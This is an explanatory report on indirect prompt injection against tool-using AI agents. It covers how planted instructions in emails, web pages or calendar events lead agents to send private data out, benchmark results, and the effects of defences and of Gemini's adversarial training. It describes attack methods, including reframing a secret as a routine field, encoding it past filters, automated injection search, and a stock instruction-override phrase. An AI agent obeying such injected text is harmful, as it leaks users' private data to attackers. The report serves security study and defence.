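# Data leaks from tool-using AI agents through injected instructions, and whether more capable models are more secure

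## How can a planted instruction make an AI agent send out private data?

In an indirect prompt injection attack, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI system will later read, such as an email, web page or shared document. These attacks are especially dangerous when the system is an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools such as a mailbox, calendar, web browser or command line. If an agent can both read a user's private messages and send messages, the hidden instructions may cause it to send the private messages to the attacker. This is called data exfiltration.

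The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after an older attack on databases (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). A few months later, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the indirect form. Criminals have since started using it. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda reported phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

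### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text, and the software around it, called the application, acts on that text. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes their exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a function call, or tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a weather tool and the location "Paris". The application runs the tool's code. It then sends the result back to the model with the original request and the model's call. The model then either answers the user or writes another call, in which case the cycle repeats.

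To send an email, the model writes a call and the application executes it, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly. But if the application executes every well-formed call, the model's output can do anything the user's account can do. The application then adds the result of each call to the model's context, the text from which the model computes its next output. The context also includes the tool descriptions, which OpenAI's software inserts into the system message, where the developer's standing instructions are held.

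### Instructions and data in one stream

The context of an email agent contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the full text of any messages the application has fetched. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Telephone networks once had the same weakness. They carried control signals on the same channel as the voice, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. AT&T ended this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*).

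Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form that asks for, say, a surname, and a carelessly built site passes them on as commands. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database treats the surname only as data. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent protection. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and the same computation handles the user's request and the stranger's email. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI has said much the same about AI browsers.

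Developers use special markers to label where the user's text begins and where a tool's output begins, and they train the model to use tool output as information but not to follow instructions in it. The labels help, but not reliably. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models represent the source of a text internally. They wrapped identical neutral passages in different labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise each label from the model's internal activity. Then they took a conversation about gardening and labelled all of it as the user's words, including passages that the model had written as its own private reasoning. The style of those passages outweighed the label, and the classifier still gave them an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and only 2% of being user text.

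In 1,000 attempts to make an agent exfiltrate data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier detected the least confusion about the source, and 70% of the time when it detected the most. On this account, the more an injection in an email sounds like the user, the more likely it is to work.

### Injections and jailbreaks

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, which is a different attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model produces output its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a jailbreak defeats the intentions of the model's designer, while an injection turns the system against its user, typically to steal data or trigger actions such as deleting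 files. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as social engineering, a category that includes phishing.

Training a model to refuse harmful content does little to prevent this. Users ask for emails to be forwarded every day, so an injected request to forward one contains no harmful content to refuse. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a perfectly safe model could follow injected instructions, because they are legitimate instructions to the model. Whether forwarding an email is harmful depends on who is asking, and a model has trouble establishing that from a single stream of text.

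When Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, in early 2023, its content filter ended the session if a user typed a known jailbreak, but the assistant complied when similar text came from a web page. Their study also describes how an attacker can leave an injection on a public page for an assistant to retrieve, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it themselves. For controlled tests, they built applications on GPT-4 and other OpenAI models, with mock tools for reading mail, sending mail and looking up contacts. In one test, an injected email led the model to read the address book and forward the injection to the people in it, whose own assistants might then read it. Those models are long out of date, but assistants with this combination of tools are now standard products.

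### The email example, step by step

Shi and colleagues describe an attacker who knows that a user regularly asks an assistant to summarise unread mail. The following example adds a few details to their description of the attack.

1. The attacker emails the user. Somewhere in the message, perhaps in text that a human reader would not see, is the injection, which directs an AI assistant to forward the user's other messages to an outside address. The attacker needs no password.
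2. The user asks the agent for a summary of recent email.
3. The model writes a call to the mail-reading tool. The application runs it and puts ten messages into the context, nine private ones and the attacker's. At this step the developer loses control of the context, because a stranger's text now sits alongside the developer's own instructions.
4. The model computes its next output from everything in the context. If the attack fails, it writes the summary. If the attack succeeds, it writes a call to the mail-sending tool, with the attacker's address as the recipient and the nine private messages as the body. The user loses control of the agent here: its next action serves someone else's request.
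5. The application executes the call. The tool name is valid and so are the arguments, and nothing in the call distinguishes it from one that the user wanted. Once the email has gone, neither the user nor the developer controls the data.
6. The sending tool reports success, and the model may still write the summary. In that case the user gets the expected answer and has little reason to suspect anything.

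The attacker can't intervene after planting the instruction, which has to work on messages the attacker has never seen and usually on a request whose exact wording the attacker can only guess. In DeepMind's formal threat model, the attacker therefore searches for the text most likely to succeed across unknown private data and requests.

### Three conditions for a leak

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make an agent dangerous: it has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out. An email assistant meets all three with just two tools, one for reading email and one for sending it, because the inbox contains private data and any stranger can add to it.

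The attack in this example requires three things: access to private data, a way for the attacker's text to reach the model, and a way to send data out. If the mailbox held only public announcements, the agent could follow the injection in full and the attacker would learn nothing private. If the reading tool returned only messages from a fixed list of trusted colleagues, the injection would not reach the model unless someone broke into a colleague's account. If the agent had no tool for sending data, the model might still follow the injection, but it could not send the messages out.

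That last remedy is hard to apply because an agent can send data out in many ways besides email. Willison's list includes requests to any web address, loading an image, and links that the user might click. A web address can contain stolen text, so an application may send private data to the attacker just by requesting an image from the attacker's server. Shi and colleagues tested an attack that uses the calendar. The attacker shares an event with the user, and the hijacked agent writes the user's private information into the event's description, where the attacker can read it.

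According to Willison, vendors have nevertheless usually repaired leaks in their own products by blocking the channel that carries data out. This leaves the model as easy to hijack as before, and it doesn't protect users who create the three conditions themselves by connecting tools from different suppliers. The conditions also apply only to leaks, since a hijacked agent can delete a user's files without an outward channel.

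### Measuring attacks

Researchers measure the danger with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The meaning of this figure depends on what counts as an attack. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools, counts each pairing of one user task with one attacker goal as an attack. Its office setting, for example, has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which makes 240 pairs, and its four settings together have 629.

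An agent that does nothing has an ASR of zero, so Debenedetti and colleagues also report utility, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. They measure it on the 97 user tasks without attacks and on the 629 pairs under attack. A pair counts as completed only if the agent finishes the user's task without any harmful side effect.

The choice of denominator can greatly change an attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a tester tries each of four injections once on each of ten test cases. Injection A succeeds on cases 1, 2 and 3, B on cases 3 and 4, C on case 5, and D on none.

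| What the tester counts | Result | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| Cases in which the best single injection succeeds | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Cases in which at least one injection succeeds | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Injections that succeed at least once | 3 of 4 | 75% |

All four figures describe the same agent on the same day. Published work uses several of these conventions. Shi and colleagues report the rate for the best single injection, measured on conversations that were not used to design it. When Debenedetti and colleagues evaluate a collection of attacks, they count the agent as failing a case if any attack in the collection succeeds.

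Repeating an attack raises its success rate further, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If an attack has a 10% chance on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports this effect in a real model. The average success rate across five attacker goals was 57% on a single try and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. If every try had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The lower average of 80% suggests that some attacks failed on nearly every try while others succeeded right away, and CAISI did find large differences between the five goals.

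The user's request also affects whether an injection works. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes an email injection that outside researchers reported against ChatGPT in 2025. It worked in 50% of tests, all of which used the same user request, to research the day's emails and check every source on a given subject. The tests don't show how often the injection would work if the user asked for a two-line summary.

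The largest differences in success rate come from how hard the attacker tries. For a static attack, the tester prepares the attack in advance and does not adjust it to the model or defence under test. For an adaptive attack, the tester repeatedly revises it based on how that particular target responds. CAISI's experiment used an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against which the strongest known attack succeeded in only 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a sample of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on office tasks that they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81%. The model is no longer current, but the gap explains why Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) warns that a defence tested only against static attacks gives "a false sense of security".

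Specialists disagree about whether more capable models will lower these rates. One intuition is that a more capable model will recognise planted instructions more often because it can better tell whose instructions it should follow. The opposite intuition is that it will follow all instructions more faithfully, including planted ones, and will use its tools more skilfully once an attacker has hijacked it.

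## How often do test agents give away data they have seen?

Researchers count leaks in staged tests because they can't attack strangers' mailboxes. They build a simulated office or bank, fill it with invented private data, give an agent an ordinary job there and plant an injection where the agent will read it. Software then checks whether the data reached the attacker.

### Staging a leak

Each of AgentDojo's four settings has a state, which is the data the agent's tools can read and change, such as an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. Debenedetti and colleagues filled the states with dummy emails, events and files, and left placeholders where an outsider could realistically write something, such as the body of an incoming email. In a test, the software puts an injection into a placeholder and the agent starts on the user's task, choosing which tools to call.

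Every user task comes with a short program that checks the result. If the user asks how many appointments are on a certain day, the program inspects the agent's answer and compares the state of the test environment before and after. Each attacker goal also has a program, which might check whether an email containing a security code went to the attacker's address. Some other test environments use a second language model to judge the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against this because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

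AgentDojo has 27 attacker goals, many of which have nothing to do with private data, and success varied greatly between them. In the 2024 tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks in the messaging setting succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of the text the tools returned there. One goal in the travel setting never succeeded. It required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information, and the agent often did only one of the two. Attacks rarely worked when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code.

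*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an older and simpler test, looked at data theft more closely. It combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, 32 of which aimed to steal data, to make 1,054 test cases. The testers give the agent a tool result that already contains an injection, so the agent doesn't have to find one itself. A theft counts only if the agent uses a tool to fetch the private data and then emails that data to the attacker.

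GPT-4 carried out 24% of the attacks, and 47% when the testers added a stock phrase telling it to ignore earlier instructions. In the data-theft attacks without that phrase, it fetched the data in 33% of cases, and once it had the data, it sent them on 98% of the time. A version of GPT-4 trained to call tools fetched the data in only 10% of cases, but then always sent them on. These rates leave out malformed responses. The attacks worked less often on the newer GPT-4o. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 8.3%, which fell to 3.8% with the stock phrase, probably because the phrase made the attack look more obviously malicious.

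### A banking agent and its customer's data

AgentDojo's leak goals mostly concern data in a source the attacker can write to, such as a security code in the inbox. An agent sees much more data during a task. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an injection could extract this other data.

They used a fictitious banking agent and the 16 user tasks of AgentDojo's banking setting, such as paying a bill or updating an address. The injection posed as an important message from the customer. It asked the agent to email certain personal details to an outside address before returning to the task. There were four versions, which asked for:

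- the account balance and home address
- the balance and password
- the balance, password and address
- the password alone

This made 64 cases for each of six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 17B. An attack counted as successful if any sensitive data leaked.

Most of the models leaked data in about 20% of cases, and Llama 4 did in 40%. The attacks also lowered most models' completion rates on their legitimate tasks by 15 to 50 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly better under attack, which suggests that results from only 16 tasks can be noisy.

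Some of this lost utility may come from the test itself. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some AgentDojo injections overwrite information the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, which makes the task impossible. When they repaired these cases and relaxed some overly strict checks, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 61% to 72%. Alizadeh and colleagues used the unrepaired version, so they probably overstate the loss of utility.

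They then used language models to help write 32 more banking tasks, for a total of 48 tasks and 192 cases. The average ASR was now around 15%, but this isn't directly comparable with the earlier 20%. The earlier average covers all six models, while the later one covers only GPT-4o, which had been among the more resistant. In the tests that compared defences, GPT-4o's ASR with no defence rose from 7.8% on the 64 cases to 11.4% on the 192. That rise may not mean much, since GPT-4o's ASR was 16.8% in a separate experiment with the same kind of attack.

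### Passwords and other personal data

Attack success depended heavily on the data requested. Requests for the password alone failed every time on all six models except Llama 4. Requests for the balance and address succeeded 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% on Llama 4.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which seems to have made the models less likely to give out anything called a "password". In their sample responses, a model asked for the balance, city and password gave the first two and declined to give the password. It still acted on the attacker's instruction, so the low rate for passwords doesn't show that these models could tell a customer's request from an attacker's.

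Even that protection weakened when the attacker asked for several things at once. Counting only leaks of the password itself, Alizadeh and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave it up in three of the 16 tasks (18.75%) and Llama 4 in two (12.5%) when the injection asked for the password and one other item. The other models leaked other data but not the password. When the injection asked for the password and two other items, every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 leaked the password at least occasionally. It's odd that GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked it when asked for one other item but not when asked for two, though with so few tasks this could be chance. A wider test with passport numbers, card numbers and other sensitive data showed the same general pattern.

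### Tasks that resemble the attack

The 48 banking tasks fall into nine categories. GPT-4o leaked most often in tasks about account information, profiles and authentication, and security alerts. It leaked less often when the customer wanted to transfer money or analyse past spending.

The likely reason is that these tasks resemble the injection. A customer who asks to see all their accounts wants the agent to look up personal data and report it, and the injection requires nearly the same thing with a different recipient. The same injection looks more out of place during a payment. But Alizadeh and colleagues did not test this explanation on its own, and tasks of this sort may also bring more private data into the context, which could raise the leak rate by itself.

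InjecAgent also found that the user's request predicted the success of a data theft better than the attacker's instruction did. Injections succeeded more often in fields that can hold almost any text, such as a social media post, than in narrow ones like the name of a calendar event.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the user leaves the agent to work out from outside content. They then ran AgentDojo's standard attack on two models with no added defence, covering all attacker goals, not just leaks.

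| What the user's request specifies | Example | ASR, GPT-4o mini | ASR, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action and all its details | Change my address to the one given here | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| The action, with details to be read from a file | Pay the bill in this file | 63.9% | 54.6% |
| Neither | Do everything on my to-do list | 87.5% | 83.3% |

A user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list has told it to take instructions from what it reads, so an injection can pass as one more item. People often delegate work to an agent to avoid spelling out every step.

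### Defences on 16 tasks and on 48

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried four defences that come with AgentDojo, all on GPT-4o. The first puts delimiters around tool output and includes an instruction to ignore any instructions inside them. The second repeats the user's request after every tool call. The third is a detector, a small classifier that scans tool output and stops the agent if it finds an injection. The fourth, the tool filter, makes the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text and prevents it from using any others.

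| Defence | ASR, 16 tasks | ASR, 48 tasks | Utility without attack, 16 tasks | Utility without attack, 48 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 11.4% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Delimiters | 7.0% | 10.3% | 78.8% | 73.1% |
| Repeated request | 0% | 7.3% | 25.0% | 79.1% |
| Detector | 0% | 1.5% | 43.8% | 47.9% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% |

Two defences stopped every leak on the 16 tasks, but neither did on the 48. With the repeated request, the agent leaked nothing on the smaller set, but it completed only a quarter of its tasks, and an agent that gets little done has few chances to leak. On the larger set, the agent worked almost normally and leaked data in 7.3% of cases. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed something similar when they compared models in 2024. Weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had hijacked them.

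The change in the leak rate with the detector, from 0% to 1.5%, could be due to chance. A rate of 1.5% in 192 cases is about three leaks, and at that rate, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no leaks in 64 independent cases. The detector kept leaks rare, but the agent finished only about half of its tasks even when it wasn't under attack.

The tool filter had the best result on the larger set. It works when the user's task only requires reading and the attack requires sending, because the agent has already removed its access to the sending tool. It can't help when the task needs the same tools as the attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues found in 17% of AgentDojo's cases.

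### The same leak in different words

The injections in the banking test were undisguised requests to send personal data to an outside address. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compared requests like these with ones that disguise the same leak as a routine technical step.

Their agent holds a made-up access token. Its standing instructions forbid sending the token anywhere except one trusted address or revealing it to the user. The user asks for a summary of a web page that the attacker controls. The agent then takes one action, either sending data to an address or finishing with a reply. The sending tool is a dummy that only records the attempt. Each trial uses a clean page and a poisoned one, and the attack counts as successful only if the agent leaks the token on the poisoned page but not on the clean one.

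Rahman and Kim began with ten types of plainly worded attack, including direct commands, text hidden in the page's code and false claims of urgency. GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials of these attacks. They then reworded the request to make the token look like a required field, a checksum or a configuration value, or to make the attacker's address resemble the trusted one.

| Model | ASR, plain requests | ASR, reframed requests |
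|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

Five of the six models leaked far more often when the request was reframed, but the percentages depend heavily on which wordings the researchers chose. On GPT-4o, two reframed versions worked in all 20 trials and two others never worked. Rahman and Kim rewrote one of the successful versions in five ways, and the success rates of the rewrites ranged from 0 to 100%, averaging 52%. They calculated that an attacker who tried three of the five would succeed at least once about 96% of the time.

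Finding a new framing that worked was much harder than rewording one that already did. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 entirely new framings, which produced no leaks in 130 trials. An attacker who has one working page therefore has a large advantage over someone starting from nothing.

According to Rahman and Kim, GPT-4o followed the reframed requests because they looked like part of its task and ignored the plain ones because they looked foreign to it. To test whether the confidentiality rule had instead made GPT-4o refuse the plain requests, and the new wording had got around that refusal, they removed the rule. The plain requests still never worked, so they conclude that GPT-4o had not been refusing to disclose a secret. The reframed requests succeeded 38.1% of the time without the rule and 31.9% with it, a difference that could be chance. Following a request because it looks like part of the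 task is an example of the confusion of instructions with data that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023. It also fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a text's style can influence a model more than its label does.

Whether GPT-4o protected the token depended on a few words in the confidentiality rule. When the rule listed forbidden acts, such as signing or encoding the token, and also banned sending it "in any form", GPT-4o leaked it in none of 120 trials. When Rahman and Kim kept the list but dropped the general ban, it leaked the token in 48.8% of trials. The wording of the attacker's page mattered too. Calling the token a credential completely stopped an attack that otherwise worked every time, much as the word "password" had made the banking models more cautious.

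### Defences against the reframed requests

Rahman and Kim tested several defences on a tool-calling agent built with Llama 3.1 8B. The agent leaked data in 21.2% of the reframed trials with no defence, 38.8% with the web page in a separate input channel, and 32.5% with SecAlign, a published method that trains a model to ignore instructions in its data. Each figure comes from a single run, so Rahman and Kim do not rank the three setups, but neither defence came close to stopping the leaks. SecAlign was working properly, since it blocked a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the undefended model obeyed it every time. Its developers had trained it on text tasks, and the protection did not carry over to an agent with tools.

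A filter that searched outgoing data for the token also failed, because it caught only exact copies and an attacker could ask the model to encode the token first. In tests on GPT-4o that mixed plain and encoded requests, the filter reduced leaks only from 56.7% to 50.0%. Rahman and Kim then extended the filter to decode the encodings they had used. This reduced leaks to zero, but a new encoding they tried afterward got through every time.

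Two defences stopped the leaks without having to recognise the attack or the token. One was a list of permitted destinations, which also blocks legitimate messages to unlisted addresses. The other divided the agent into a planner, which never sees the web page, and a reader, which never holds the token. The divided agent leaked in none of 80 reframed trials and still produced acceptable summaries of nine out of ten clean pages. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that these zeros follow largely from the design, since a reader without the token can't leak it.

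A separate model whose only job was to look for injections flagged all 80 reframed pages and no clean ones. But its instructions described the behaviour to look for, so it would probably do worse against an attack its developers had not foreseen.

### From test agents to agents in use

None of the models in the banking study or *The Framing Gap* is current, and four of the six in the latter are very small by today's standards, with fewer than ten billion parameters. The standard AgentDojo attack, which is similar to the one in the banking study, hardly works on some newer models. Ma and colleagues found that it succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. But its wording is fixed and has been public since 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used adaptive attacks written by another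 model, and these succeeded against GPT-5 in 30% of cases within four independent attempts.

The tasks are also shorter than much real work. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo tasks take three steps on average and InjecAgent tasks take one. Rahman and Kim's agent also takes one step, so they could not test whether an attacker might get around a defence by having the agent send the token in pieces.

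Invented data make a leak easy to recognise. Rahman and Kim's token has no legitimate use in the task, so any message containing it that goes to an outside address is a leak. But a customer's home address belongs in some outgoing messages and not in others. Testers using realistic data would have to decide which recipients should have it and count how often a defence blocks a message the customer wanted to send.

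A finished product may also behave differently from the model inside it. Rahman and Kim tried several of their attacks on ChatGPT, using their own account and a made-up secret, and it leaked the secret in none of 48 trials. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.4%, and they could not tell which of the product's protections was responsible. Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, used a different technique and got ChatGPT, then running version 5.2, to send a fictitious user's birthday to their server. They demonstrated this leak once but did not measure how often it would happen.

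## What did Google DeepMind learn from attacking and retraining Gemini?

Most of the injections in those academic tests had fixed wording. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, attacks its own models with software that repeatedly rewrites an injection until it works. In May 2025 Shi and colleagues described how well Gemini 2.0 and eight added defences withstood these attacks, and how much training Gemini 2.5 on the attacks reduced leaks. They also concluded that more capable models are not necessarily more secure.

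### One injection for many conversations

The main test is like the earlier email example, but the private data is in the conversation instead of the mailbox. A user mentions something private, such as a passport number, while chatting with an assistant built on Gemini. The user then asks for a summary of recent emails, which include the attacker's message. The attack succeeds if the model emails the private information to the attacker. A second version uses a shared calendar event instead of an email.

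In simplified notation, the threat model of Shi and colleagues has the attacker choose the injection δ that maximises

E[ P( M(s, u, δ) = a(s) ) ]

- δ is the text of the injection, the only thing the attacker controls.
- s is the private information in the conversation, and u is the user's request. The attacker knows neither.
- M(s, u, δ) is the model's output when its context contains all three.
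- a(s) is the function call that sends s to the attacker.
- P is the probability that the model produces this call.
- E is the average over all the private information and requests that the attacker might encounter.

An injection that worked every time on one user in ten, and never on the rest, would score 0.1. One that worked 60% of the time on every user would score 0.6, so the attacker should choose it.

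DeepMind estimated this average using synthetic conversations, because it cannot be calculated over all real ones. Gemini wrote the conversations and included invented private details. The attack software developed injections on some of them, and the testers measured success on others it had not seen. For the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google used 500 unseen conversations with invented passport numbers. The attack success rate was the share in which the best injection extracted the passport number.

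Google considers an injection attack harder to carry out than a jailbreak. Someone attempting a jailbreak can read the model's refusal and rephrase the request, and many different harmful answers count as success. An injection has to make the model produce a valid call to the right tool, containing the attacker's address and a number the attacker has never seen. It also has to work repeatedly, in conversations with different users the attacker doesn't know.

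But an attacker with access to the same model can invent similar conversations, test injections on them, and send out only the one that worked best. DeepMind's software automates this process. According to Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the company makes these attacks as strong as it can, because a weak attack provides little information about how vulnerable a system is.

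### How the four attacks search

Shi and colleagues used four automated attacks, called Actor Critic, Beam Search, TAP and Linear Generation. Each tries many versions of an injection and builds on the ones that do best, but the attacks use different feedback and make different kinds of changes.

Actor Critic and Beam Search use the target model's probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the attacker can combine these into a probability for the whole malicious function call. Suppose a revised wording raises the chance of a leak from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The attack would still nearly always fail, but the attacker can see the improvement and continue from there.

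In Actor Critic, a second language model writes an injection, receives its probability of success and writes a more persuasive version. It repeats this until an injection works across conversations. Beam Search starts with a plain request to email the private information to the attacker. If the target model doesn't comply, the software adds random tokens to the end of the request. It keeps tokens that raise the probability of a leak and replaces those that don't. The added text can be meaningless to people.

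TAP stands for "tree of attacks with pruning". Other researchers designed it to make models produce forbidden content such as hate speech, and DeepMind adapted it to data theft. A language model writes several variations of an injection, the software discards the least promising, and the model writes further variations of the rest. TAP often produces inventive scenarios such as role-play. It needs only the text of the target's replies, not its probabilities, so an outsider could run it. Linear Generation also has a language model write the injections, but one after another instead of in a branching tree.

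### Gemini 2.0 without added defences

When Shi and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.0 with no added defences, in every setting at least one of the four attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time. The cost was under $10, which an attacker would pay only once because the same injection can be sent to any number of people. The attacker has to write one text for many unknown conversations, but in practice this gave users little protection.

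The success rate of the best attack matters more than the average across attacks, because an attacker can try all four and use whichever works. A model that resisted three of them completely would still be unsafe if the fourth succeeded 90% of the time.

The rates might be lower outside the laboratory. Gemini wrote all the conversations, including those held out for measurement, so they probably resemble each other more than real people's chats do. A passport number is also easy for a model to find and copy. It would be harder to write one injection that extracts whatever is most sensitive in a long conversation about health or divorce.

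### Eight defences, each tested twice

Shi and colleagues at DeepMind next tested eight defences that don't require retraining the model, some from published research and some their own. Broadly, these defences either change what the model reads or check its inputs or outputs.

In the first group, in-context learning adds example injections to the prompt, each with the correct response. Spotlighting marks the retrieved text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's words. Paraphrasing has a model reword the retrieved text, which may break an injection that depends on exact wording.

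The second group includes classifiers trained to recognise injections, perplexity filters, and self-reflection, in which the model reviews its own behaviour for signs of an attack. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so these filters can catch the random tokens that Beam Search adds. An injection written as a fluent paragraph is much harder for them to detect.

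Google DeepMind tested each defence against static attacks and against adaptive attacks, which the attack software found by searching again with the defence in place. The adaptive attacks were at least as successful as the static ones in 16 of 24 cases. According to Google DeepMind, spotlighting and self-reflection worked well against static attacks but were much less effective against adaptive ones.

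In the other eight cases, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one, probably because the search didn't find the best available injection in the time it had. An attacker who knows about the defence could always send the old injection unchanged, so a fair estimate of the danger in those cases would use the static attack's higher figure.

The same reasoning applies to every success rate in the study. Each rate is for one injection that the software found, and a better search might have found another that worked more often. Apart from sampling error, each rate is therefore a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve. A rate of 80% is strong evidence that a model is vulnerable, but a rate of 5% is weaker evidence that it is safe, because the testers may have missed a more effective injection.

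This makes adaptive tests hard to compare between companies. Two developers can compare their results if they run the same static collection of injections, but if each runs its own adaptive search, one can report a better result simply because its attackers are less skilful.

### Training the model on the attacks

DeepMind then tried to make the model itself more resistant, through adversarial training. The procedure had three steps.

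1. The automated attacks produced a large number of injections that worked on Gemini.
2. The researchers placed these injections in realistic scenarios with sensitive information, and paired each scenario with the response the model should have given. That response carries out the user's original request and ignores the injection.
3. They fine-tuned Gemini on the pairs, meaning that they continued its training on these examples so that the correct responses became more likely.

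Gemini was supposed to complete the user's task despite an injection, rather than refuse. A user who asks for a summary of ten emails still wants it if one of them contains an injection. A model that stopped whenever it saw something suspicious would protect the user's data, but anyone could disable it by sending a suspicious email. Google DeepMind reports that the training did not significantly affect Gemini's performance on normal tasks.

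After training, the researchers ran the attacks again, this time optimising them against the new model. They had used the email tool in training but held out the calendar tool to test whether the training generalised. The results for TAP differed greatly between the two tools.

| Tool | Used in training | TAP success, Gemini 2.0 | TAP success, Gemini 2.5 | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
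| Email | Yes | 99.8% | 53.6% | 46.2 |
| Calendar | No | 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 |

Training prevented nearly half of the leaks that TAP had caused on email, but only about one in twenty on the calendar, which the training hadn't covered. Little of what the model had learned about email attacks helped it resist attacks through the other tool. This is a serious limitation for a commercial assistant, which may connect to dozens of tools and gain new ones after training, because an attacker can choose the least protected one.

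Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47% in the attacks' success rate. That figure is in percentage points (the old rate minus the new one). The average relative reduction is about 54%.

The absolute and relative reductions can differ by much more. *Gemini 2.5* reports a success rate for Beam Search of 67.2% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reduction of 63 percentage points, or 94%. A company might report either number as a percentage, so readers need the rates before and after to know how many attacks still succeed.

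Google DeepMind trained Gemini on examples from the same kind of automated attack that it later used to test the model. The comparison therefore measures resistance to familiar methods of attack, even though the attack software wrote new injections for the new model. A human attacker with an idea the software never tried might do better. Google DeepMind acknowledges that no model is completely immune and that determined attackers might still find new weaknesses. It says the training aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

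### What a static test would have shown

Shi and colleagues also measured the effect of the training with a static test, in which the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. A company that ran only this test could have announced that training stopped about four out of five previously successful attacks.

The retrained model did much worse against adaptive attacks. TAP still succeeded more than half the time on email and nearly always on the calendar. The 18% correctly measured how the new model handled old injections, but an attacker has no reason to keep using injections that have stopped working. When a new model version comes out, the attacker can run the search again for another few dollars.

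Training may widen the gap between results on static and adaptive tests. A model that has seen thousands of injections can learn features those texts share, such as tone or typical phrases. It would then do well on any static collection with the same features, but an adaptive search drops them as soon as they lower its success rate. CAISI's new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet revealed a similar gap.

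Shi and colleagues at DeepMind got their best result by combining defences. When they gave the retrained model a prompt that warned it about injections, the attack success rate dropped to 6.2%. A warning plausibly works better on a model that has learned from many examples of injections.

A rate of 6.2% would still be high for a product with many users. If real conversations resembled the synthetic ones, an attacker who reached 1,000 users with the same injection could expect to get private data from about 62 of them. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes defenses in its products beyond the model itself, including separate detection models and system-level safeguards.

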